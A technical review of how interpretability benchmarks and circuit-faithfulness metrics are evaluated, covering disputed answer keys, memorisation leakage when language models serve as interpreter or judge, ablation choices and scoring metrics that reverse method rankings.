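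The test with more examples should take little compute. It needs about 1.1 million runs for 1,000 prompts, but the network is tiny, with activations only 64 numbers wide. Long runtimes limited exact patching on larger models, but they don't justify leaving this result unexplained.

### When the key is a written explanation

Written explanations are also hard to check because people can disagree about what they claim. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues encountered this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) when they compared an AI agent's explanations with published ones. One dispute concerned head 2.6 (head 6 in layer 2) of the language model Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had called it a previous-token head, meaning that it copies information from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and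 colleagues re-tested the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. The previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases.

If each text supplied one case, the 95% interval is about 34% to 50%, so the head probably does not attend mainly to the previous token in general text. But 42% is still far above chance, except in very short texts, because there are many other tokens to attend to. The published label also describes the head's role in IOI, where it passes information about the giver's first mention to the next position. A head could do this reliably in IOI and behave differently elsewhere. The re-test is therefore good evidence against the label as a general description but weak evidence against it as a description of the IOI circuit.

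The attention measurement also needs a definition. Many heads put much of their attention on the start-of-text marker when they are largely inactive. Haklay and colleagues' attention tool ignores that marker and rescales the remaining attention, so a re-test that included the marker could give a lower percentage for the same head.

They also checked a larger group, the "value fetcher" heads in LLaMA-7B. In an entity-tracking task much like entity binding, these heads are supposed to retrieve the right object. Haklay and colleagues ran three tests on 500 examples:

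- how often the head attended most to the correct object;
- how often its output, translated directly into words, favoured a wrong object from the prompt;
- how often replacing its activation with one from another prompt raised the correct object's probability by at least 1%, which would suggest that the head had been working against the right answer.

Some heads did not behave as expected from their label. For each test, Haklay and colleagues highlighted the ten heads that fitted worst. This helps in choosing heads to examine, but any group of 40 heads has a worst ten, even if all of them fit the label well. A builder who wants to change labels therefore needs to choose a threshold in advance.

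Simpler checks of the key itself are also worthwhile. In the entity-tracking key that Haklay and colleagues reproduce, head 11.23 appears under three different labels. These may all be correct, since a head can do different things at different positions in the prompt. If so, a scorer that stored only one label per head would mark two valid explanations wrong. For a task about coloured objects, their summary lists the model as GPT-2 Medium, but the caption to the list of heads lists it as GPT-2 XL. All the listed heads exist in both models, so code that loaded the wrong one would run without an error and test unrelated heads.

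### Handling a disputed key

When a submission or an outside reader challenges a label, the builder should first write down the exact claim behind the label, including the model, task, token position and ablation. The builder should then re-test the claim on new data, using both fresh prompts for the original task and general text. For head 2.6, the decision would depend on the results.

| New IOI prompts | General text | Decision |
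|---|---|---|
| Label holds | Label holds | Keep it |
| Label holds | Label fails | Limit the label to IOI |
| Label fails | Label holds | Keep the general description and remove the claim about IOI |
| Label fails | Label fails | Withdraw it or replace it |

The builder should set the measure and the threshold before running the test, and should also run it on undisputed heads. If other previous-token heads reach 90% on the same texts, the disputed head's 42% is low. If none gets above 45%, the threshold is probably too strict. Ideally, whoever runs the re-test should not know which submission would gain from a change.

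Some disputes end with more than one acceptable answer, and the key should then list them all. A reference circuit can have one version for zero ablation and another for counterfactual ablation. A head can have a label for each position, or a broad label and a narrower one. Each alternative needs its own supporting test, because every addition makes a random guess more likely to be right. With seven possible labels, a random guess is right 14% of the time if the key accepts one label and 29% if it accepts two.

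A check that doesn't depend on anyone's wording can help decide between groupings of heads. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The published grouping for IOI in Pythia-160M scored 0.10, compared with −0.24 for random groupings, and the one for coloured objects scored only 0.02. The measure tests which heads belong together, but not whether the description of their function is right. It also can't settle the dispute about head 2.6, because there is no other previous-token head in its group to swap it with.

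Until a dispute is settled, the harness should keep both labels and report the score under each. The Pythia-160M key has 14 heads. Suppose a method explains 10 of the 13 undisputed heads correctly and gives head 2.6 the alternative label, which the re-test supports. It scores 10/14 = 0.71 under the original key, 11/14 = 0.79 if the key accepts the alternative, and 10/13 = 0.77 if the harness excludes the head. One disputed head can therefore reverse the order of two methods whose scores differ by less than 0.07. The record should also include the original label, the re-test data and results, and the reasons for any remaining disagreement, so that later readers can judge the dispute differently without repeating the experiments.

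## Leakage when a language model is the interpreter or the judge

Explaining a circuit's components by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to language models. One model, the interpreter, is the method under test. It receives a known circuit, runs experiments on each component and describes what that component does. Another model, the judge, is part of the harness and compares these descriptions with published ones.

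An interpretability benchmark should test whether the interpreter can derive an explanation from experiments. An interpreter trained on the published analysis can answer without the experiments, and the task's name or a familiar prompt may be enough for it to recall the analysis. Tool output can also reveal the answer, because it identifies attention heads by the same numbers as the published lists. The judge's prompt is another risk, because it may include the head's number or offer so few choices that the judge matches an empty description to the right one.

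### An agent and a single pass

Haklay and colleagues, who also re-tested head 2.6, built an interpreter on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. They tested the interpreter on six circuits from earlier papers. For each component, it received 20 prompts and the token position to study. It had tools to show where a head attends, translate a component's output directly into words (the logit lens), and replace an activation with one from another prompt. In each round it read the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

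For the baseline, the harness ran the same tools on ten prompts and Claude explained the results in a single pass. GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. A separate score, which needed no judge, measured how well the groups agreed with the published groups. The agent did about as well as the baseline, and neither consistently matched the experts.

The tie may mean that the agent learned nothing from its extra experiments. Haklay and colleagues object that the score doesn't account for how the agent reached its conclusions. For head 9.9 in IOI, for example, the agent swapped the order of the names, added a third person and tried verbs other than "gave", which the baseline could not do. But both systems began with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. If those already show a head's role, further experiments can't raise the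 score.

The judge also had to choose one of the published descriptions, so a description with no content could still count as correct. If the judge fell back on the largest group whenever it was unsure, it would be right this often:

| Task and model | Components | Published groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
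| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The agent's prompt narrows the choice further. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. All eight attention heads belong to one published group and all four MLP blocks to the other. The agent can see from the prompt which kind of component it is studying, so a description that reflected only this could score 100%. Someone who knew the published groups and chose the largest one at each token position would get 20 of 27 components right for coloured objects and 7 of 8 for acronyms. The accuracies on these tasks are hard to interpret without such baselines.

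### What Claude remembered

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude directly, without tools, for all the information it had about the IOI circuit. The answer they print puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right group, by layer and head number. It omits the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and adds two wrong entries to the list of heads that detect repeated names. GPT-5 put only six of the 18 heads in the right group and credited the discovery to the wrong organisation.

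An interpreter that wrote down what Claude recalled could therefore score 16/18 = 0.89 with a perfect judge. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. Its descriptions were also imperfect, even though it knew most of the answers. So neither an interpreter's silence about recognising a task nor its mistakes are good evidence that it hasn't memorised the circuit.

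Guessing is harder to detect than recall. Claude said in every run that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it often outlined an algorithm similar to the published one. Few circuits have published explanations, and those circuits share many parts, so a model can guess well from general knowledge of the field, without knowledge of the particular paper.

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each tool's real output with a randomly permuted copy:

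result = (1 − α) × real output + α × permuted output.

They ran both systems on IOI with α set to 0 and to values from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using three random seeds. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially at higher values.

A simple case suggests why the results could hold despite so much noise. Suppose a head puts 0.85 of its attention on the recipient's name, which is typical of head 9.9, and the permutation moves that peak to a random word. If we ignore the small remaining weights, the attention splits as follows.

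| α | Attention on the recipient | Attention on the random word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Within one prompt, the false peak is larger than the true one when α is 0.6. But if the permutation differs between prompts, the false peak moves while the true one stays on the recipient, so a careful reader of ten prompts could still find the true peak. The logit lens is even more robust, because its permuted peak lands on one of about 50,000 tokens, usually an irrelevant word, and leaves the recipient's name near the top of the list. We would therefore expect the flat stretch up to 0.7 both from a model that reads its evidence well and from one that relies on memory. Haklay and colleagues accept both possibilities.

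The fall above 0.7 is good evidence that the tool results affect Claude's answers. But memory may still contribute at low noise. Heavily permuted results contradict the remembered answer instead of just failing to support it, so Claude might use its memory to interpret results that look familiar and abandon it when they look wrong. A run with no tool results would measure memory without this conflict. The test also covers only IOI, the one circuit that Claude could recite.

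### Grouping heads without published explanations

Haklay and colleagues proposed the swap-based measure described earlier as an alternative to published answers. For each pair of heads, the measure swaps the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes. It then averages the two changes in the model's predictions over 40 prompts.

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, while the agent averaged 0.03, the single-pass baseline −0.08 and random groupings −0.28. On entity tracking, the experts scored 0.17, the agent −0.13 and the baseline −0.09. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored better tended to agree more with the published ones. In Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (a rank correlation of 0.03).

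The measure works only for attention heads, so it excludes the greater-than task. It also can't detect memorisation, because an interpreter that recited the published IOI groups from memory would get the same 0.21 as the experts. Two heads that barely affect the output may look alike even if they do different things, because exchanging them changes little. Haklay and colleagues describe the measure as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose among an interpreter's runs.

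### Circuits with no published explanation

An interpreter can't reproduce a memorised explanation of a circuit that nobody has explained. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built AgenticInterpBench on this idea in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* The benchmark uses 84 of the small models that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits, and leaves out IOI because of the risk of memorisation. Khan and colleagues traced each of the 163 components back to the program it implements, wrote a note on its role and gave it one of five tags: indicator (detects a property of a token), mapper (transforms each position separately), combiner (merges signals), aggregator (summarises several positions) or router (moves content between positions).

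The interpreter observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by changing activations. It can try up to three hypotheses per component, and it also has to infer the overall task from the circuit and five input–output examples.

| Interpreter's model | Tag accuracy | Description score | Task accuracy | Task accuracy without causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
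| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A baseline that runs no experiments would probably come close to Qwen's tag accuracy of 0.67. The benchmark has 43 attention components, which matches the number of aggregators and routers combined (32 + 11), and 120 MLP components, which matches the number of mappers, combiners and indicators (72 + 33 + 15). Only attention can move information between positions, so the aggregators and routers are very probably the attention components and the rest are MLPs. If so, tagging every attention component as an aggregator and every MLP component as a mapper would score 104/163 = 0.64. The description scores separate the models better than the tag accuracies do.

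An interpreter can take a different shortcut to task accuracy by guessing the task from the examples. In one example, the model outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3 for the letters c, x, a, which is enough to guess that it computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without their prescribed workflow. It matched their interpreter's task accuracy (0.767) but changed activations in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the model, and in four it inferred the task without loading the model.

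Removing either the observation stage or the causal tests lowered task accuracy for every model, by 1 to 18 percentage points. Both stages therefore seem to contribute. But each run still included the other stage, so none of them measures how well the interpreter would do without access to the model's internals.

To test the interpreter on a naturally trained model, Khan and colleagues used a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The circuit came from a 2025 paper published after the interpreter models' reported training cut-offs. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had the best description score on the synthetic circuits, but on the natural one it often treated a component as important because the logit lens linked it to the answer, even when changing the component had little effect. Ten components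 are too few to rank the models precisely, but the results suggest that good performance on small compiled programs may not transfer to naturally trained models.

AgenticInterpBench is public, so later models may train on its notes, and its circuits would then no longer be new to them. An interpreter could also find the answers during a run. The annotation files list each component's role beside the input–output examples, and Khan and colleagues' interpreter has tools for listing directories and reading files. Anyone who runs the benchmark should check that those tools can't reach the annotations.

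### Scores without the model's internals

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around the comparison that the circuit studies lack. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to use a hidden rule to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car described by ten fields. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and a third learned no explanation.

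Every method uses the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from these and, if the method includes a tool, from the tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1's answers that match the model's.

| Extra evidence beyond the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
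|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a program that searches decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

If a model explains itself truthfully, asking it works better than any of the tools. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, clearly improve on the ten answers alone, with relevance patching adding about four or five points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into more readable features) and circuit tracing give no reliable benefit. Without the answers-only baseline in the first row, it would have been easy to credit them with the roughly 75% that can be reached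 without access to the model's internals.

The last row complicates the case for the gradient methods. The search program uses no internals, only the ten answers and the knowledge that the rule is a tree, and it comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching for models with false explanations. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how much a tool can help an ideal predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2),

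where I is the information the tool adds about the answer, in nats, once the predictor has the examples, any explanation and the new input. If I is 0, an ideal predictor gains nothing. But GPT-5.1 is not an ideal predictor, so a tool could raise its score just by helping it use the ten examples better.

There is stronger evidence that the gradient methods add information. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well each inferred rule named the right fields, using F1, which combines precision and recall. For models without explanations, relevance patching reached 78%, compared with 68% for the tree search and 62% for the ten answers alone. In a separate analysis of the car models, whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in logit-lens and autoencoder scores. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on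 which field was being scored, regardless of how the model used it. However, the rules are artificial, and each field has its own labelled words in the prompt, which probably helps methods that assign importance to words.

The same problem affects methods that turn activations directly into text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether such descriptions contain anything that the input text doesn't already supply. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second model and lets it complete a prompt, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the second model to answer questions about activations. The questions, such as what a country's currency is, came from six sets used in earlier evaluations.

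With Llama-3.1-8B as both models, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline reached 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, and an ordinary Llama averaged 64% when it answered the questions from the reconstruction. These questions can therefore show that the input survives in the activations, but not that a method has read anything the target model added.

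A fairer test needs facts that only the target model has learned, so Li and colleagues trained target models on invented people. When the people's attributes fitted their names, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. Shuffling the attributes cut this to 3%, and when the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored 0 on all six attributes. The 72% score seems to come mostly from the describing model's own associations with names.

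Li and colleagues also reversed the situation and trained the describing model, but not the target, on invented people. LIT still averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, compared with 24% and 35% when both models had been trained on the people. The researchers argue that a faithful method should have scored 0. This seems too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and a model trained on them could sometimes guess correctly. But training the target on the people made no visible difference to the scores, which supports their conclusion better than the scores being above 0. However, a simple probe trained on the target's activations scored only 25% in the later experiment, so the activations may have held little readable information about the invented people for any method to describe.

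### Auditing the interpreter

An auditor can separate memory, guessing and evidence by running the same interpreter under different conditions.

| Check | What changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Recall test | The interpreter gets the task name and one example, but no tools | Correct head numbers or group names |
| No internals | It gets the usual prompt and the model's answers, but no activations | A score close to the normal one |
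| Permuted evidence | It gets another component's results under this component's number | A description that fits the number and not the results |
| Neutral names | The harness hides the task and model names and renumbers the heads | A fall in the score |
| Unpublished circuits | The circuit has no public explanation | A much lower score than on published circuits of similar difficulty |

The recall test should run several times on every model in the harness, including the judge. It should have separate questions for head numbers and general mechanisms, since Claude could give only the general mechanism for entity tracking. An interpreter's failure to recall a circuit doesn't rule out leakage, because the right results may still prompt it to recall something that a direct question doesn't.

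For permuted evidence, real results from another head are better than random noise. Suppose the harness runs every experiment on head 8.6, which reduces later heads' attention to the repeated name, but labels the results 9.9. An interpreter that relies on the evidence will describe head 8.6, while one that relies on memory will describe 9.9, which copies the recipient's name to the output. Both descriptions are coherent, so the interpreter has no obvious sign that the evidence is mislabeled.

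Neutral names don't fully hide the task, because the interpreter still has to read the prompts, and anyone who knows the field will recognise an IOI sentence. Rewriting the sentences would hide the task better, but Rai and colleagues' results suggest that different wording can also change the circuit. The builder would first have to confirm that the published roles hold on the new prompts.

The comparisons also need enough components. At an accuracy of 0.75, the standard error is 0.10 with the 18 heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit and about 0.04 with all 143 components in Haklay and colleagues' six tasks. Comparing the two conditions component by component helps because it shows which descriptions changed.

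### Testing the judge on wrong explanations

The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation won't advance the field without automated evaluation, and that tools for evaluating the evaluators don't exist yet. A benchmark builder can still measure how often a judge accepts explanations that are known to be wrong. Haklay and colleagues report no validation of their judge.

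Khan and colleagues compared their two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two human raters. The judges scored each description independently, and the harness kept the lower score. The human raters scored 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) between the humans and the judges was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions. Between the two humans, it was 0.83 and 0.96, respectively.

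Taking the lower of the two judges' scores reduces the advantage a model gets from favouring its own descriptions but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge independently accepts 80% of other models' descriptions and all of its own. A description by Claude then passes both judges 64% of the time, while an equally good one by Gemini passes 80% of the time because only GPT-5.4 can reject it. Khan and colleagues found the same general pattern of results with each judge separately, so self-preference probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. Using a judge that isn't one of the models being scored would avoid the problem.

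The wrong explanations should resemble ones an interpreter might write. The builder can assign correct descriptions to heads from other groups, or reverse one claim in a correct description. For example, IOI's name movers raise the score of the name they attend to and its negative name movers lower it, so changing "raises" to "lowers" makes a correct description of a name mover wrong. The set should also include descriptions that use the original paper's terms but get the mechanism wrong, and empty ones such as "this head helps the model predict the right name". The judge needs a "none of these" option, and its prompt shouldn't contain the head's number or the interpreter's name.

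The results can then be used to correct the measured score. If the judge accepts a share s of correct descriptions and a share w of wrong ones, a measured accuracy p corresponds to a true accuracy of (p − w)/(s − w). With p = 0.70 and s = 0.95, the true accuracy is 0.64 if w = 0.25 and 0.44 if w = 0.50. The correction assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the interpreter's real ones, so people should also read a random sample of the descriptions that the judge accepted.

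## How prompt and scoring choices change reported results

Two research groups can test the same circuit in the same model and publish different scores without either making a mistake. The best-studied case is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. A year later, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reported that some other reasonable procedures gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0%.

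### Six choices in an ablation test

The 2024 paper breaks an ablation test into six choices. It also lists the choices used in seven earlier studies, and no two studies matched on all six.

| Choice | Options | Effect on the IOI circuit's score | Rule in MIB's circuit track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons or learned features | Not tested | Several allowed, with a common measure of size |
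| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Edges score substantially higher than nodes | Edges, with a node counted as all its outgoing edges |
| Value | Zero, noise, a mean or the value on another input | Another input scores lower than a mean | Value on the paired counterfactual |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | All positions score lower | All, since submissions list no positions |
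| Direction | Remove the clean signal or restore it | Not tested | Remove it |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Not tested | Everything outside it |

The expected result for a good circuit depends on both the direction of patching and the set of components patched. When the tester runs the clean prompt, ablating the circuit should sharply reduce performance, while ablating everything else should preserve it. MIB uses this second test. The tester can also run the counterfactual prompt and insert clean activations into the circuit, which should restore the right answer. This differs from the second test because the inserted activations also affect later components through connections outside the circuit, so a circuit can pass with help from edges it doesn't include.

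Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads with mean values and distinguished between token positions. Ablating edges instead raised the score. Edge ablation also ablates unlisted connections between heads in the circuit, so those connections probably favoured the wrong name on balance. Using values from another input instead of means lowered the score, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

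The circuit also scored higher when the recipient came second, as John does in the Nick sentence, than when the recipient came first. A preference inside the circuit for the second name would produce this pattern. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 3.5 for the circuit, and the preference adds 1 to both when the recipient comes second and subtracts 1 from both when the recipient comes first. The plain ratio is 4.5/5 = 0.90 with the recipient second and 2.5/3 = 0.83 with the recipient first. Subtracting the empty circuit's score under MIB's Bob counterfactual would give 3.5/4 = 0.88 in both orders.

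The score also depended on the number of prompts used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and the score rose steadily as the researchers added more.

Mueller and colleagues have since standardized most of these choices for MIB's circuit track, along with the pairing of prompts, the metric and the ten circuit sizes. Their size rule lets a method submit single neurons, each counted as a small fraction of its block's outgoing edges. Submitters can still use any ablation to find a circuit. Counterfactual ablation generally does best, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the harness also uses it to score circuits. No stated rule sets the name order, although the public prompts examined earlier all put the recipient second. These rules make MIB scores comparable with one another, but not with the original 87%.

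### The same circuits under another ablation

The 2024 paper found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One of them helps Pythia-2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component is mean-ablated, the model picks the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. When the components instead take their values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model is never right, because those values point to the other sport. The circuit also scores 0% with this second ablation, but much higher with mean ablation. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything it needs to answer, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

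More recent circuits show the same problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for twelve circuits from several model families. When values from another input replaced everything outside the circuit, all twelve recovered at least 0.91 of the behaviour and six recovered 1.00. Under zero ablation, the scores ranged from 0.24 for IOI in Gemma-2 2B to 1.00 for IOI in Phi-2. A reader who saw only the zero-ablation scores would conclude that the method had failed on Gemma, although the other scores make all twelve circuits look equally good.

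As with the disputed edge in X-Proportion, the 0.24 may mean only that the Gemma circuit relies on components outside it for information that every prompt shares.

### Averaging before or after dividing

The order of averaging and dividing matters most when the full model's preference is weak on some prompts. In this example, m(empty) = 0.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(full) | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
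| m(circuit) | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| f | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.38 |

The circuit seems to fall slightly short of the model if we take the ratio of the means (2.00/2.25 = 0.89), but seems to overshoot it by more than a third if we take the mean of the ratios (1.38).

The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the values of f, with each prompt weighted by m(full). Prompt 1 therefore counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The gap between the two averages is

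mean of ratios − ratio of means = −Cov(f, m(full)) / mean of m(full).

Here the covariance is −1.09, so the gap is 1.09/2.25 = 0.49. The two methods agree when f is uncorrelated with the strength of the model's preference. For the IOI circuit, the mean of ratios was substantially higher, so f must have tended to be higher on prompts where GPT-2 had only a weak preference.

A few prompts can cause much of this. The 2024 paper reports individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. For example, a prompt with m(full) = 0.01 and m(circuit) = 3 has an f of 300, or 30,000%. In a set of 1,000 prompts where m(full) averages 4, that prompt adds 0.30 to the mean of ratios but less than 0.001 to the ratio of means.

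With CMD, the harness can also take each prompt's distance from 1 before averaging. For the two prompts above, this gives 0.63, compared with 0.11 using the ratio of means and 0.38 using the mean of ratios.

Wu and colleagues give a good reason to prefer the ratio of means. They searched for a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt, so no circuit had to compromise between prompts, and f still varied greatly. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of the ideal f of 1, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Such extreme scores tend to come from prompts where the full model's response is weak, and the absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts. When the response is weak, the most important edges lose more of their effect than the minor ones, so the edges left out of a circuit account for a larger share of the remaining effect.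 Wu and colleagues argue that errors on these prompts should count less in an overall score. The ratio of means does this because it weights each prompt's f by m(full).

The 2024 paper gives the variation more weight, arguing that a circuit can look faithful on average because its errors cancel. This can happen even when no denominator is small. If m(full) is 4 on two prompts and the circuit gets 0 on one and 8 on the other, both averages give f = 1.00, although the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. Reporting the spread of m(circuit) − m(full) would reveal these errors without inflating those on prompts with weak responses.

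### Greedy and ranked-choice accuracy

A benchmark builder may want to remove prompts that the model gets wrong before scoring circuits. The number removed depends on how "wrong" is defined. The conference version of Mueller and colleagues' paper gives these accuracies on IOI.

| Model | Greedy | Ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 | 1.00 |
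| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Llama, the largest model, scores worst under greedy scoring but perfectly under ranked-choice scoring. It always gives John a higher probability than Nick, but on 29% of the prompts it gives some other word a higher probability than either. That word isn't necessarily a mistake, since "Nick offered a nail to the mechanic" is also a good sentence.

With two names to choose from, ranked-choice scoring counts a prompt as correct exactly when m is above 0. A ranked-choice filter would therefore remove almost no IOI prompts, while a greedy filter would remove about 290 of Llama's 1,000 and 10 of Qwen's. With the greedy filter, the two models would be scored on different prompts. The greedy filter could also change a single model's score. Suppose Llama has m(full) = 4 and m(empty) = 0 on every prompt, and a circuit recovers 0.80 of that difference on the prompts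 that pass the filter and 0.40 on the others. The circuit's f is 0.80 with the filter and 0.68 without it.

Mueller and colleagues consider ranked-choice scoring closer to the circuit track's metric, which also compares only listed answers. They consider greedy scoring a better fit for the causal variable track, because most tasks there require the model to produce the expected token. This seems right, but ranked-choice scoring can give too high a score to a model that can't do the task. GPT-2 scores 0.06 on the colour questions under greedy scoring and 0.30 under ranked-choice scoring. A ranked-choice filter would keep 15 of the 50 questions, while random guessing would get 12 or 13 right.

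### Changing the answer letters

Accuracy on the original prompts is also a poor predictor of accuracy on their counterfactuals. The next table gives greedy accuracy on the colour questions after different changes to the prompts. "Random letters" replaces A, B, C and D with letters such as E, Z, F and L.

| Model | Original | Digits | Random letters | New noun | New colour | New noun and colour |
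|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Qwen can match a colour to its label when the labels are A–D or 1–4, but it gets only about half of the questions right when the labels are random letters. The same change cuts its accuracy on the 1,188 easier ARC questions from 0.73 to 0.26, so the small size of the colour test set does not explain the drop. Some of the misses may be format errors, since greedy scoring also marks an answer wrong when the model gives a letter that is not on the list.

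Llama answers accurately when the letters are random but less accurately after some changes of content. In the published example, changing the noun gives "A banana is pink" and changing the colour gives "Salmon meat is yellow". Both are false, and Llama's accuracy on these two kinds of question is 0.70 and 0.72 respectively. Changing both gives "A banana is yellow", which is true, and accuracy rises to 0.96. Llama therefore seems to rely partly on prior knowledge of bananas and salmon, not only on the stated colour.

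These drops matter most in the causal variable track, where Mueller and colleagues remove every example that the model gets wrong on the clean prompt or any counterfactual used. Qwen gets 26 of the 50 public test questions right with random letters and 30 right when the answer also moves. If only questions it gets right under both conditions are kept, between 6 and 26 remain. For a featurizer that succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error would be 5.7 percentage points on all 50 questions, 8 points on 26 and 16 points on 6.

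Filtering can also hide a shortcut. If Llama fails mainly when a statement contradicts its knowledge, most of the surviving questions are ones where the two agree, and the auditor can't tell which one the model used. Filtering also undermines CMD, because it removes the errors that a faithful circuit should reproduce. A builder who filters should therefore also score the unfiltered set.

### Metrics that reverse a ranking

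On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, NAP-IG, a refinement of NAP that scores single neurons, is the best method by CPR but one of the worst by CMD. It scores 1.87 on CPR, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs, but 0.33 on CMD, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs (lower CMD is better). The table's scores for the BlackboxNLP entry that selects edges by bootstrapping come from Arad and colleagues.

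| Method | CPR, public | CPR, private | CMD, public | CMD, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bootstrapping entry | – | 1.22 | – | 0.45 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A CPR of 1.87 means that many of the circuits favour the right answer by a much larger margin than the full model does. This exaggeration improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. The harness also ranks by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD, and this difference can affect results even more than the exaggeration. On IOI in Qwen, EAP with counterfactual ablation has a CPR of 0.26, slightly worse than random circuits at 0.28, but a CMD of 0.15, far better than their 0.72. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

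Even within one metric, the leaderboard's plain average and its sigmoid-based Score column can rank entries in opposite orders because they combine tasks differently. The sigmoid flattens out at high values, so a very high score on one task can't fully make up for a low score on another.

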